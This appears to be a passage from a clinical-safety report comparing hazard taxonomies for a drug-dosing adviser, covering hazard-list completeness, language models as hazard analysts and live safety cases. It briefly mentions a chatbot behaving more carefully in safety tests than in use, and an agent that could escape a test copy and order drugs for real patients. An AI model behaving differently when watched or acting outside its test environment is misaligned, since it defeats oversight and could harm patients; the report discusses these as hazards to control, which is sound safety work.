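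- **Outdated rule:** The rule-based adviser halves the dose of a drug when kidney function is below 30. The manufacturer has since raised the threshold to 50, but nobody has changed the rule. A patient whose kidney function is 40 is about to receive an overdose.
- **Copied habit:** The learned adviser recommends too little of an antibiotic for a very heavy patient, because the hospital's clinicians have always underdosed such patients.
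- **Silent interaction:** The ward starts using a new drug that slows the clearance of a blood thinner. The learned adviser recommends the blood thinner's usual dose and gives no warning.
- **Public chatbot:** The supplier releases a chatbot version built on a general-purpose model, after testing it only with clinicians. A man at home asks how much of a painkiller to take. He doesn't mention his weak kidneys, and the chatbot doesn't ask. It gives the usual adult dose, which is too much for him, and suggests that he check with a pharmacist. He doesn't.

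| Scheme | Outdated rule | Copied habit | Silent interaction | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Thomson's levels | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Kurd and Kelly's criteria | | | Tolerance of input faults | |
| Hazard contribution modes | | Expected and accurate | Unexpected and accurate | Unexpected and accurate |
| Cause checklists | Concept drift | Wrong labels | Data drift | Inadequate specification of the operating context |
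| AILuminate | | | | Specialised advice, but acceptable |
| MIT repository | Lack of capability or robustness | Unequal performance across groups | Lack of capability or robustness | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| EU Code | | | | |

The entries are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones. The copied habit, for instance, could also go under "lack of capability or robustness". "Concept drift" is a term for learned models, but it describes an outdated rule too. The chatbot's answer counts as accurate because it matches the ordinary adult dose, and as unexpected because the supplier never saw what happens when somebody leaves out kidney function. Clinicians mention it when they ask about a dose.

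### Why eleven cells are empty

**Outdated rule.** Kurd and Kelly's criteria are for neural networks, and this version of the adviser doesn't contain one. The case for using hazard contribution modes is stronger, because Smith and colleagues think they could also apply to other software whose behaviour is hard to specify in advance. But a rule with a threshold of 30 isn't hard to specify, and ordinary hazard analysis can deal with it.

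**Copied habit.** The developers took past prescriptions as the target function, so the unsafe dose counts as correct under Kurd and Kelly's criteria.

**Public chatbot.** The same criteria need a specified set of inputs and a target function, and a general-purpose chatbot has neither. It accepts any text, including a question that leaves out the patient's kidneys. (The silent interaction does have a place, because a drug that reached the ward after training is outside the learned adviser's specified inputs.)

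The **AILuminate** benchmark tests general-purpose chatbots, so it does not cover the three events inside the hospital's own software. Adding a chat window to the learned adviser would not help much, because an answer that omitted the interaction would still be acceptable if it carried a disclaimer.

**EU Code.** The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models but not the AI systems built from them, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It therefore doesn't cover the first three events. It may cover the chatbot's underlying model, whose developer must consider software that others could foreseeably build around it, but one man's overdose is too small to be a systemic risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and threats to critical sectors as examples of what developers must consider.

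### What each scheme sorts

The levels give the same result for all four events, so they cannot distinguish between them. They are useful earlier, when the supplier needs to know whether the product requires a full safety life cycle.

The other schemes can be used together on the copied habit, because their classifications can all be right at once and each leads to different work. The output is expected and accurate, and a more accurate model would only copy the habit more closely, so the team should compare doses with a limit from outside the hospital. If the hazard is classified as "wrong labels", pharmacists have to correct the training data. Classifying it as "unequal performance across groups" gives the team a reason to report test results by patients' weight.

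Kurd and Kelly's criteria and the hazard contribution modes are closer alternatives, since both concern what a learned component does. Only the modes cover the copied habit, so a team with time for just one of the two should use the modes unless its network keeps learning after release. The criteria require further learning to preserve earlier correct outputs, and the modes have no equivalent requirement.

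Recent AI taxonomies also differ in how they group risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that IBM's risk atlas groups risks by origin, such as training data or a model's output, while one half of the MIT repository groups them by consequence. A biased answer could therefore appear under "training data" in one and "discrimination" in the other, even when the people classifying it agree on what happened.

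### Are the older schemes better on omissions and old knowledge?

It is only partly true that schemes from the age of expert systems are stronger on missing and outdated knowledge, and that those of the 2020s are stronger on misuse, wide deployment and a model's own unwanted behaviour.

The older work treats omissions more seriously. Two of Fox and Thomson's four levels concern failures to notice or anticipate something. A program that only checks for drug interactions and never recommends a drug might belong at level 2, because its main danger is failing to warn of an interaction. In AILuminate, by contrast, specialised advice is the only category with a rule that an answer can break by omission, specifically by leaving out the disclaimer. The EU Code's four specified risks don't cover a missing warning either.

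Fox and Thomson warn that research often shows past medical practices to be ineffective or even hazardous, but none of their levels is specifically for outdated advice. A neural network that keeps recommending an outdated dose can still meet Kurd and Kelly's requirement for predictable behaviour.

The newer lists of causes are more precise. Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of *dataset shift*, including data drift and concept drift under the names covariate shift and concept shift:

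| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the learned adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The ward admits more elderly patients |
| Prior shift | The mix of outputs | More patients than before need a reduced dose |
| Concept shift | The relationship between inputs and outputs | The same patient now needs a higher dose because bacteria have become resistant |

A team could quite easily detect a change in patients' ages by monitoring them. Concept shift is harder to detect because the patients may look exactly as they did before.

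Fox and Thomson anticipated misuse and suggested limiting access to professionals whose registration the supplier can confirm, or to named people and organisations with a contract. Either restriction would have prevented the man at home from using the chatbot. But if somebody posed as a clinician to find out the lethal dose of a drug, the application would still be at level 1. By contrast, AILuminate has a category for suicide and self-harm, and the MIT repository has a domain for malicious actors.

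The levels also don't depend on the number of users. A dosing chatbot is at level 1 whether it serves one ward or ten million people, while scale is central to the EU Code. The taxonomies also differ on a model's own behaviour, such as when the chatbot is more careful in safety tests than in ordinary use. The MIT repository covers this behaviour, and under the EU Code it could contribute to loss of control. AILuminate doesn't cover it, although it is just as recent. It grades the answers a model gives during a test, so such a model could receive a good grade.

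### Published mappings between taxonomies

A team that has classified its risks under one taxonomy may not want to reclassify them when a customer or regulator uses another. Several groups have therefore published mappings, often called *crosswalks*, that link entries in different taxonomies.

*AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes a large IBM project that links AI risk taxonomies. Its developers put several taxonomies into a shared machine-readable structure, including the MIT repository, a US government framework and a list of security risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. They recorded links between entries in a standard mapping format. They also linked risks to software that detects them and to recommended actions, so a user who finds a risk can see what to do about it. Many taxonomies lack such links, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* notes that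 some exist only as text in research papers.

A link between two entries does not mean that the same events belong under both. The software company Akka provides an example. In Akka's *Hazard reference*, AILuminate's "specialised advice" corresponds to OWASP's "misinformation", which covers the confident output of false facts. But AILuminate's raters don't check whether advice is true:

| Chatbot's answer | AILuminate: specialised advice | OWASP: misinformation |
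|---|---|---|
| Ten times the safe dose, stated confidently, with a disclaimer | Acceptable | A problem |
| The right dose, without a disclaimer | Unacceptable | No problem |

The classes cover the same subject but give opposite results for both answers. A supplier that used a good AILuminate grade to show that its chatbot does not spread misinformation would be relying on a test of something else. The mapping also has no entry for seven of AILuminate's twelve categories, including violent crimes and self-harm, but those gaps are less dangerous because a user can see them.

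*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks match controls and pay too little attention to differences in legal status, in who or what the rules govern, and in what counts as a risk, so a mapping can fail "silently". The paper compares ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, with the US framework and the EU's AI Act. All three involve some form of risk assessment, but a certificate for the supplier's management system would not show that its dosing adviser complies with the Act. The paper proposes comparing purpose, subject, treatment of risk, controls and evidence separately, and keeping three verdicts on risk instead of merging them into one. This takes more work than a single table of matches, but the user can see where the frameworks stop matching.

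Researchers can also test a taxonomy by trying to fit a large set of cases into it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) did this for workplace AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for employees. It used 8,356 generated risk scenarios, 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study of agents' behaviour. A language model matched the generated scenarios to an existing taxonomy of generative-AI risks, while people matched the incidents and failures. The researchers then looked for common themes among the cases that did not fit and extended the taxonomy to cover them, which resulted in 15 main categories and 44 subcategories.

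Applying the old and new taxonomies to the same cases tests coverage better than comparing category names does, and a hospital could do it on a small scale with its medication incidents. The results depend on how strictly people interpret the categories. A language model used to pick the closest category may find one for almost any case, so somebody should check a sample of the matches as well as the cases that matched nothing.

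The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT researchers and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, industries and other subjects. Such a map can show that many documents discuss a risk, but not whether anyone controls it well. The taxonomies in these mappings all date from the 2020s, so a team that also uses older schemes from safety engineering will probably have to link those to the newer taxonomies itself.

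### Judging the schemes by four criteria

Coverage is how many of the four events have a place in the scheme. Boundaries are clear if two analysts would usually choose the same class. A path to evidence means that the class tells a team what to test or show. A stable scheme remains usable as AI systems change. Apart from the counts, the ratings below are rough judgements:

| Scheme | Coverage | Clear boundaries | Path to evidence | Stability |
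|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Thomson's levels | 4 of 4 | Fair | Good | Good |
| Kurd and Kelly's criteria | 1 of 4 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Hazard contribution modes | 3 of 4 | Fair | Good | Good |
| Cause checklists | 4 of 4 | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| AILuminate | 1 of 4 | Good | Good, for its own rules | Fair |
| MIT repository | 4 of 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| EU Code | 0 of 4 | Fair | Good | Uncertain |

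A high coverage count can be misleading, since the levels cover every event by putting them all in one class. The EU Code covers none of the events because of which events were chosen. If the chatbot had helped somebody make a nerve agent, the Code would have a class for it and the hazard contribution modes would be of little use. A taxonomy's definition of a hazard can also exclude an event, whatever its classes are. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) criticised the car industry's functional-safety standard for defining hazards as the result of malfunctions. That definition leaves out a driver who becomes complacent because the car seems cleverer than it is. It would also leave out the copied habit, because the model does what its developers trained it to do.

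AILuminate has the clearest boundaries between categories of these taxonomies because its raters have written rules and a simple task. Ghosh and colleagues tell them to decide whether an answer breaks any rule, without having to choose which one. Lists of causes often have blurred boundaries. When Ladkin shared a list of machine-learning failure modes with safety engineers, Ganesh Pai, who helped to develop the hazard contribution modes, replied that some entries were failures of components and others were problems in development that could cause them. Two analysts could therefore classify the same event differently and both be right. The hazard contribution modes are clear only after a team has agreed on a reference for accuracy. The EU Code relies heavily on judgements of degree. An example framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes cyber risk partly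 as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and experts could easily disagree about what is significant.

Each hazard contribution mode has a list of suitable evidence, and each level indicates whether a safety case is necessary. The EU Code requires developers to state in advance which risks they would accept and what safeguards they would need as risks increase. They must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier their models have reached.

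The MIT repository is much weaker here. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that the repository is too broad to be of much practical use and doesn't show how to measure any single risk, though it was never meant to provide measurements. The same paper finds that AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies, is easy to trace to compliance rules but laborious to apply. These criticisms come from the designers of a rival taxonomy for audits, but they seem fair. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes an MIT tool that displays incidents and governance documents beside each class of risk. Past incidents can help in choosing what to test, but they can't show that a particular adviser is safe.

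The MIT repository has more than doubled in size, but its subdomains have increased only from 23 to 24. Its three causal questions predate the repository, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) attributes them to a 2016 classification by Yampolskiy. AILuminate has changed more. According to AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, an early version identified 13 hazards but tested for only seven of them. The first full version tests for 12.

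The EU Code is too new to judge. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. They had assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years, according to the Future of Life Institute, which reproduces their warning.

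### Choosing a combination

The team should first list its own system's hazards, then choose one scheme for each decision it still has to make. It may need to decide how much safety work the application requires, how an accurate or inaccurate output could endanger someone, what to correct in development, and what the model could do outside its intended use. The team can leave out any scheme that wouldn't change these decisions.

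| System | Schemes to use | Schemes to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-use expert system | Fox and Thomson's levels to set the amount of work, guide words such as "omission" to find missing advice, and "concept drift" as a prompt to review old rules | Hazard contribution modes, AILuminate and the EU Code |
| Learned component | Hazard contribution modes for its outputs and a cause checklist for its data and training; Kurd and Kelly's criteria as well if it keeps learning | AILuminate and the EU Code |
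| General-purpose model, for its developer | The EU Code's risks for severe capabilities, AILuminate for unwanted answers, and the MIT repository to look for gaps | Fox and Thomson's levels, until the model has a medical use |
| General-purpose model, for a hospital that uses it | The schemes for a learned component, applied to the hospital's own use, and the levels | The EU Code, except as a source of questions for the developer |

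The levels are for clinical software, so a car manufacturer would use its own industry's ratings. An expert system connected to a learned component needs both sets of schemes, because a team that classified only the learned component could miss an outdated rule in the expert system.

The choice also has to change with the product. When the supplier turns its learned adviser into a public chatbot, the work on hazard contribution modes remains useful, but the reference for accuracy must allow for people who leave out important facts. The supplier should add AILuminate to test how the chatbot handles requests about self-harm, and decide whether the public should have access at all.

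## How hazards are missed and how the list is kept current

Even a team that chooses its methods and taxonomies well can leave a hazard off its list. The dosing team missed allergies at first because nobody had designed the adviser to read them, and it can't prove that no similar gap remains. But it can estimate how much is missing and make sure it finds out quickly about any event the list doesn't cover.

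### Why nobody can prove that a list is complete

A team cannot prove that its hazard list is complete, because it has no full set of hazards to compare the list with. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI assistance in safety engineering, argues that nobody can verify completeness before a system is in use. New kinds of failure come to light only through incidents, often years after engineers have settled the design.

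Searching every possibility is impractical too. Suppose the adviser reads 20 items from the patient record, each of which can be right, wrong, missing or out of date. That gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, without counting what the clinician does. Broomfield (1997), in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, considered two ways to search the software inside machines. Analysts can work back from a hazard to every software event that could lead to it, or work forward from each event. He concluded that neither is feasible alone because the search becomes unmanageable.

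A team can prove that it applied all five SHARD guide words to every information flow in its diagram, but it can still miss hazards because the diagram may omit a flow or stop too early. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* makes this criticism of traditional methods in general. It argues for broader hazard analysis because a predefined system boundary limits the risks a team considers. If the dosing team draws its boundary around the ward, it may never consider what happens when a patient goes home with a repeat prescription for a dose that was right only during an acute illness.

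The result also depends on who does the analysis. *Using Ontologies and Machine Learning for Hazard Identification and Safety Analysis* (Daramola, Stålhane and colleagues, 2013) describes HAZOP as essentially subjective because it relies on the team's experience and creativity. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, and regards this as legitimate disagreement. He offers no experimental evidence for the figure, but in the insulin-pump comparison described earlier, no two of the three analyses correlated.

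### Entries that conceal a gap

Poorly worded entries make gaps harder to see. White (2019), in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, examined 54 hazard descriptions from logs that manufacturers and care organisations had sent to NHS Digital, which at the time provided national IT systems for the health service in England. White, a safety engineer there, looked for four elements in each description: a cause, an effect on the intended care, a hazard and a harm.

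| Content of the description | Number |
|---|---|
| A cause | 20 |
| An effect | 27 |
| A cause and an effect | 2 |
| A hazard | 0 |
| A harm | 0 |

These counts cover only 49 of the 54 descriptions. When White also read the fields for the hazard's name and its clinical impact, he found harm to a patient described in just two of the 54 entries. A typical description is "loss of N3 connection" (N3 was the NHS's broadband network at the time). A reader can't tell from this which patients are in danger.

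White did not count missing hazards, so his study measures the quality of the entries and not the completeness of the logs. The two are connected, however. If the dosing team's log contained "server restarts", "record locked" and "network down", all three might be causes of undertreatment, and a reviewer could easily fail to notice that nothing in the log concerned overdose. White did the classification himself, but a clinical safety officer who read the same descriptions also found them confusing and complained that they did not describe harm to patients. (A clinical safety officer is the qualified professional whom the NHS standards make responsible for this work.)

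As a remedy, White proposes describing each hazard as a sequence of cause, effect, hazard and harm. For the allergy hazard, the dosing team might write:

> The adviser cannot open the allergy record (cause), so it recommends penicillin without a warning (effect). An allergic patient is about to receive the drug (hazard) and may go into shock (harm).

White also surveyed local NHS organisations. He contacted 221, but only seven answered any of the questions. All seven chose the right definition of a hazard from three options. Five then labelled the four parts of a short accident scenario, in which a wrong code in a health record leads to a patient receiving unnecessary statins. None labelled all four as White did.

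White's own answers are open to question. He counted "risk calculator gives incorrect rating" as the hazard and marked three people wrong for calling it a cause. In the method he later developed, a wrong risk score is an effect, and the hazard is the wrong care the patient then receives. Even if he had accepted "cause", nobody would have got all four right. Seven replies are too few to generalise to the NHS, but they suggest that people who can recognise the definition of a hazard may still struggle to apply it.

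### Three ways to estimate what is missing

A second team can repeat the analysis and draw up its own list of hazards, and the overlap between the two lists allows a capture–recapture estimate like the one given earlier. The second team must finish before it sees the first team's work, because people tend to agree with what they have just read, and the overlap would then be no use for the estimate.

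High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that a hazard list is complete. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. Two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed each case, and they agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. But somebody had already described the hazards and chosen the driving situations. Two engineers who each listed hazards from scratch might agree much less.

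Checking the list against incident records can reveal hazards that no analyst imagined. White cites a review by Magrabi and colleagues of 850 safety events involving health IT in England between 2005 and 2011. The IT failures were hazardous in 68 percent of the events, and three events resulted in death. The dosing team could sort such reports into those that match a listed hazard and cause, those that match a listed hazard but have a new cause, and those that match nothing on the list.

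Causes that appear only once in the records are a useful clue to how many remain unseen. Suppose the hospital sorts 200 reports of wrong doses by cause, and 12 of the causes appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the second number by the first:

12 ÷ 200 = 0.06

The next report therefore has about a 6 percent chance of having a cause the hospital has never seen. The chance would be much lower if most causes had appeared many times. The estimate leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it assumes that future reports will resemble past ones, which may stop being true when the hospital introduces a new adviser.

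Broomfield built a whole method on incident records. He analysed more than 300 computer-related incidents, using raw data from several companies, and used the results to select and adapt existing safety techniques. The method, called HAZAPS (Hazard Assessment in Programmable Systems), has four stages:

1. Analysts identify the parts of the system that are critical to safety.
2. They use fault tree analysis to find what contributes to each hazard, and write safety requirements.
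3. They turn the requirements into operating tasks and draw these on a diagram of events over time.
4. They look for weaknesses in the requirements, using principles from HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis.

The method combines backward and forward searches, so analysts don't have to follow every path in either direction. Broomfield tried it on a printing machine and a water treatment plant and reported that it was effective. He also acknowledged that his framework for assessing requirements had "not been proved complete". More incident records would not have proved it complete, because they cover only what has already gone wrong in existing systems. According to Siddique, concerns about liability and intellectual property also usually keep outsiders from seeing incident databases.

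Whenever a clinician changes the adviser's recommendation, the hospital can ask for a reason and try to match the reason to an entry in the hazard log. If no entry matches, the log may be missing a hazard or a cause.

Reviewing overrides is not enough, because clinicians have no reason to object to a dose based on an outdated weight. The hospital should also have a pharmacist check a random sample of confirmed recommendations, examining the patient as well as the record. If the pharmacist checks 300 and finds no hazard missing from the hazard log, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the share of recommendations with an unlisted hazard. At 50,000 recommendations a year, that could be up to 500.

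### Language models as hazard analysts

Daramola and colleagues write that a HAZOP typically takes four to eight people one to eight weeks. To reduce that effort, they built a tool that finds similar cases in earlier HAZOPs and suggests their causes, effects and safeguards for reuse. Experts can revise these suggestions for the new system and store the result. Such a tool is most useful for products that resemble older ones, and it can carry over the earlier team's omissions.

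Large language models can suggest hazards without a library of similar cases. Siddique summarises several trials. In the earliest, from 2023, Diemert and Weber found that 64 percent of a model's responses to hazard-analysis questions contained useful information. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 for STPA, and an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it produced. In 2025, S. Qi and colleagues (not the group that designed DeepSTPA) tried to automate HAZOP with four leading models, and between 19 and 37 percent of the resulting scenarios were valid.

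The 2023 test was easier to pass, because a response can contain something useful along with several mistakes. These figures therefore do not show that models got worse. None of the three shows how many hazards the models missed.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and a fourth co-author had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses without human help. The models used STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which analysts study how normal variations in different activities can combine. Both models' work had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

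Wu and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026 with nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In every case, a car produced drive force when it should not have. The models received the driving situation, such as the road, the weather and the speeds, and described what could happen and who was at risk. They then rated the danger under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. The standard combines severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm) into a rating from A to D, with a lower class, QM, for cases that need no special safety requirements.

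Another language model scored the descriptions against those of the original engineers. Certified engineers also scored a sample of 180 outputs, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. The results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Best score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Naming everyone at risk | 1.00 |
| Explaining how the event unfolds in this situation | 0.20 |
| Choosing the overall danger rating | 0.26 |

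The last score weights rare and common ratings equally. For comparison, a short set of fixed rules scored 0.17, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and omitted the distance. The situation summary printed with the example mentions the distance but no hill, so the model may not have been told about the hill. A similar omission for the dosing adviser would be to write "the patient receives too much" without mentioning that the patient's kidneys failed overnight.

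Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made dangerous errors more common. They wrongly put 41 percent of the cases that needed safety requirements into the lowest class, up from 15 percent without the instruction. These errors are worse than overrating a hazard, which costs money, because an underrated hazard may receive no safety measures.

The test covers one type of malfunction, and Wu and colleagues warn that it does not represent the full range of hazards in cars. It also gives a model no credit for finding a valid hazard that the engineers missed, because it scores answers against the engineers' descriptions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* has the same limitation. It reports high accuracy on STPA tasks, but it tests the software on analyses that engineers and researchers had already completed. To find out whether a model adds anything new, independent experts would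 have to judge each suggestion missing from the original list.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review focused on medical devices, found that studies repeatedly report missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, and weak suggestions for reducing risk. A team is likely to think of the common hazards without help, so the missed rare ones matter most.

### When a model and a team overlook the same hazards

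A model's list can also make the team's own search worse. Siddique describes four ways this can happen when engineers review a draft from a model:

- The draft influences what they regard as a relevant hazard.
- They spend most of their time checking its entries and little time looking for others.
- They doubt a hazard they found themselves if the model did not mention it.
- Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and allow less time for the analysis.

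He puts illustrative numbers on these effects. An engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards, and the model finds 65 percent. The four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find what the model missed to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10 percent of its normal level. Together, they find:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer would have done better without the model. Siddique compares this with other ways of working:

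| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer works alone | 85% |
| The model drafts the list and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| The model only formats and cross-references the engineer's work | 84% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One engineer finishes a list, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these percentages in real safety work. He states that a model's draft does no harm if the model finds at least 74 percent of the hazards, but his formula gives 84 percent with the same numbers.

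In the fourth row, Siddique assumes that everyone misses 12 percent of the hazards because the engineers and the model have the same blind spots. Independent mistakes account for only about 0.1 percent. Removing the model from this group would lower the share of hazards found by less than 0.2 percentage points, since the three engineers already find almost every hazard outside those blind spots. The last row doesn't allow for shared blind spots. If the model found only a tenth of the hazards that the engineer missed, and the engineer accepted 70 percent of its suggestions, the gain from adding the model would fall from about five percentage points to one.

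A model and the engineers will probably miss some of the same hazards, because the model may have learned from the same standards, textbooks and published analyses that the engineers use. If few of these mention patients who lose weight quickly, both may overlook the hazard of using an outdated weight.

Using a second model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were known. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which complicates the result. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy.

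People can contribute ideas that models rarely produce. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared human and AI college admissions essays, ideas for unusual uses of objects, and responses to problems between people. The human ideas in areas that models seldom covered were at least as good as others on measures such as creativity and effectiveness. The gaps persisted across 66 models, and having people work with AI did not close them. None of these three studies involved hazard analysis, so they are a reason for caution but do not show how many hazards a team and a model would both miss.

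The dosing team should therefore write its own list of hazards before it consults a model. It could then ask the model what the list is missing, and have a nurse and a pharmacist who have seen neither the list nor the model's suggestions write their own. The log should record where each entry came from. As Siddique points out, two failure-mode tables can look identical even though engineers thought hard about one and merely accepted a model's suggestions in the other.

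### Hazards that arise during testing

A hazard list written for the system's use on the ward may omit dangers that arise before the system is deployed. Suppose the supplier turns its chatbot into an *agent* (a system that can carry out tasks by operating other software) that can read records and place orders. The supplier tests it in a copy of the hospital's record system, with invented patients.

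This test is safe only if nothing in the copy can reach the real hospital. If somebody has left a working connection to the live ordering system, the agent could order a drug for a real patient while trying to complete its task. This could happen even if the agent had no harmful aim and no component failed. The clinician's review would not prevent it, because no clinician is treating the invented patient.

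Broomfield wrote in 1997 that tests of safety-critical systems must take account of the environment and human interactions, and that engineers must identify what should not happen as well as what should. For an agent, this applies to the test itself. The team could add an entry like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A real patient is about to receive a drug that an agent ordered during a test |
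| Cause | The test copy can reach the live ordering system |
| Assumption | The copy is isolated |
| Check | Before each test, engineers from outside the test team look for connections to live systems |
| Further controls | The live system refuses orders from test accounts, and a person watches the test and can stop it |
| Reopen when | The agent gains a new tool, account or connection |

If an agent got out of its test environment, the review should establish whether anyone had foreseen this, which assumption failed and how the hazard log should change. Removing the connection the agent used would prevent a repeat of that event, but the agent might find another way out. The new log entry should therefore cover any route from the test to a real patient.

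Customers and regulators could more easily check for such gaps if developers explained how they look for hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers of advanced AI describe their hazard-analysis method in their published safety frameworks. Developers without a structured method could try STPA on a narrow problem first, and people already working in system safety could learn it within a few weeks. Outside readers of the description should check whether the analysis covers testing as well as release.

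### Reopening the hazard log

The hospital needs to decide in advance which events will reopen the log. Under the two NHS standards, as White explains, organisations must have a process for managing safety incidents after a system enters use. They have to identify, assess and resolve problems quickly, and understand how each one affects the safety case. Incidents should not be the only trigger, because many changes can invalidate a claim before anyone is hurt:

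| Event | Claims to recheck | Example for the dosing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | The hazard is on the list, and its controls work | A nurse notices a double dose that the adviser and a clinician both missed |
| Retraining | Earlier test results still apply | The new version underdoses patients with healthy kidneys |
| New users or patients | The operating context still fits | The hospital starts using the adviser on a kidney ward |
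| A new tool or connection | People still control the system's actions | The adviser can now renew prescriptions automatically |
| New medical knowledge | The rules and dose limits are correct | A manufacturer raises a kidney threshold |
| A failed assumption | Every argument that uses the assumption | The laboratory changes its units without notice |

The safety officer should start with the hazard and follow its links to the rest of the safety case. Suppose a test shows that clinicians catch only half of dangerous doses. The estimate of dangerous doses per year was based on a catch rate of 90 percent, so it must change. The ratings for overdose and undertreatment, and any other claim that relies on the clinician's review, may change too. The team also has to check whether each new control creates a new hazard. For example, a second confirmation screen might prevent some overdoses but delay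 urgent antibiotics.

Keeping the list current depends on people reporting what they see. A doctor who fears blame for confirming a bad recommendation may correct the dose without telling anyone. White points to civil aviation's "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training but can be punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

Somebody must also have the authority to stop use. The hospital could divide that authority as follows:

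- Any clinician can ignore the adviser for one patient.
- The senior nurse or pharmacist on duty can suspend it on a ward.
- The clinical safety officer can suspend it throughout the hospital.

None of them should need the supplier's permission or have to prove that the adviser caused the problem. Restarting should be harder than stopping. For example, the safety officer and a senior clinician might both have to agree, after recording what they changed and which tests they repeated. The hospital must also practise working without the adviser, because undertreatment may increase during a suspension if staff have forgotten how to calculate doses by hand.

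### Updating the safety case from live measurements

In a *dynamic safety case*, engineers connect claims to measurements from the system in use. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the claim comes up for review without waiting for an incident or an annual audit. Kurd and colleagues had a related idea for aero-engine controllers. For the dosing adviser, a simpler version might include:

| Claim | Live measurement | Limit that triggers a review |
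|---|---|---|
| Clinicians catch at least 90 percent of dangerous doses | 40 planted errors a month | They miss ten or more |
| The adviser uses recent kidney results | The age of the result behind each recommendation | More than 1 percent are over a day old |
| The ward's patients resemble those in the tests | The share with poor kidney function | It rises from 2 percent to 3 percent |

The limits need some thought, because measurements vary by chance. If clinicians really catch 90 percent of dangerous doses, they will miss four of the 40 planted errors in an average month. They would miss ten or more by chance in only about one month in 200, so such a result deserves attention. If their true rate had fallen to 70 percent, the limit would reveal the change in about four months out of five. A stricter limit would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms. (The software must withdraw each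 planted dose before anyone can give it to a patient.)

It is sensible to let software tighten restrictions automatically but not relax them. If the kidney results are out of date, the adviser can stop making recommendations straight away. When the results are current again, a person should find out why they were late before turning the adviser back on.

Live measurements can update only the claims that somebody has connected to them, so they can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the safety case. The hospital should also track overrides, complaints and incidents that match no entry in the log. It should review each one rather than wait for a threshold such as ten a month, because a single unexplained event may be the first sign of a missing hazard.
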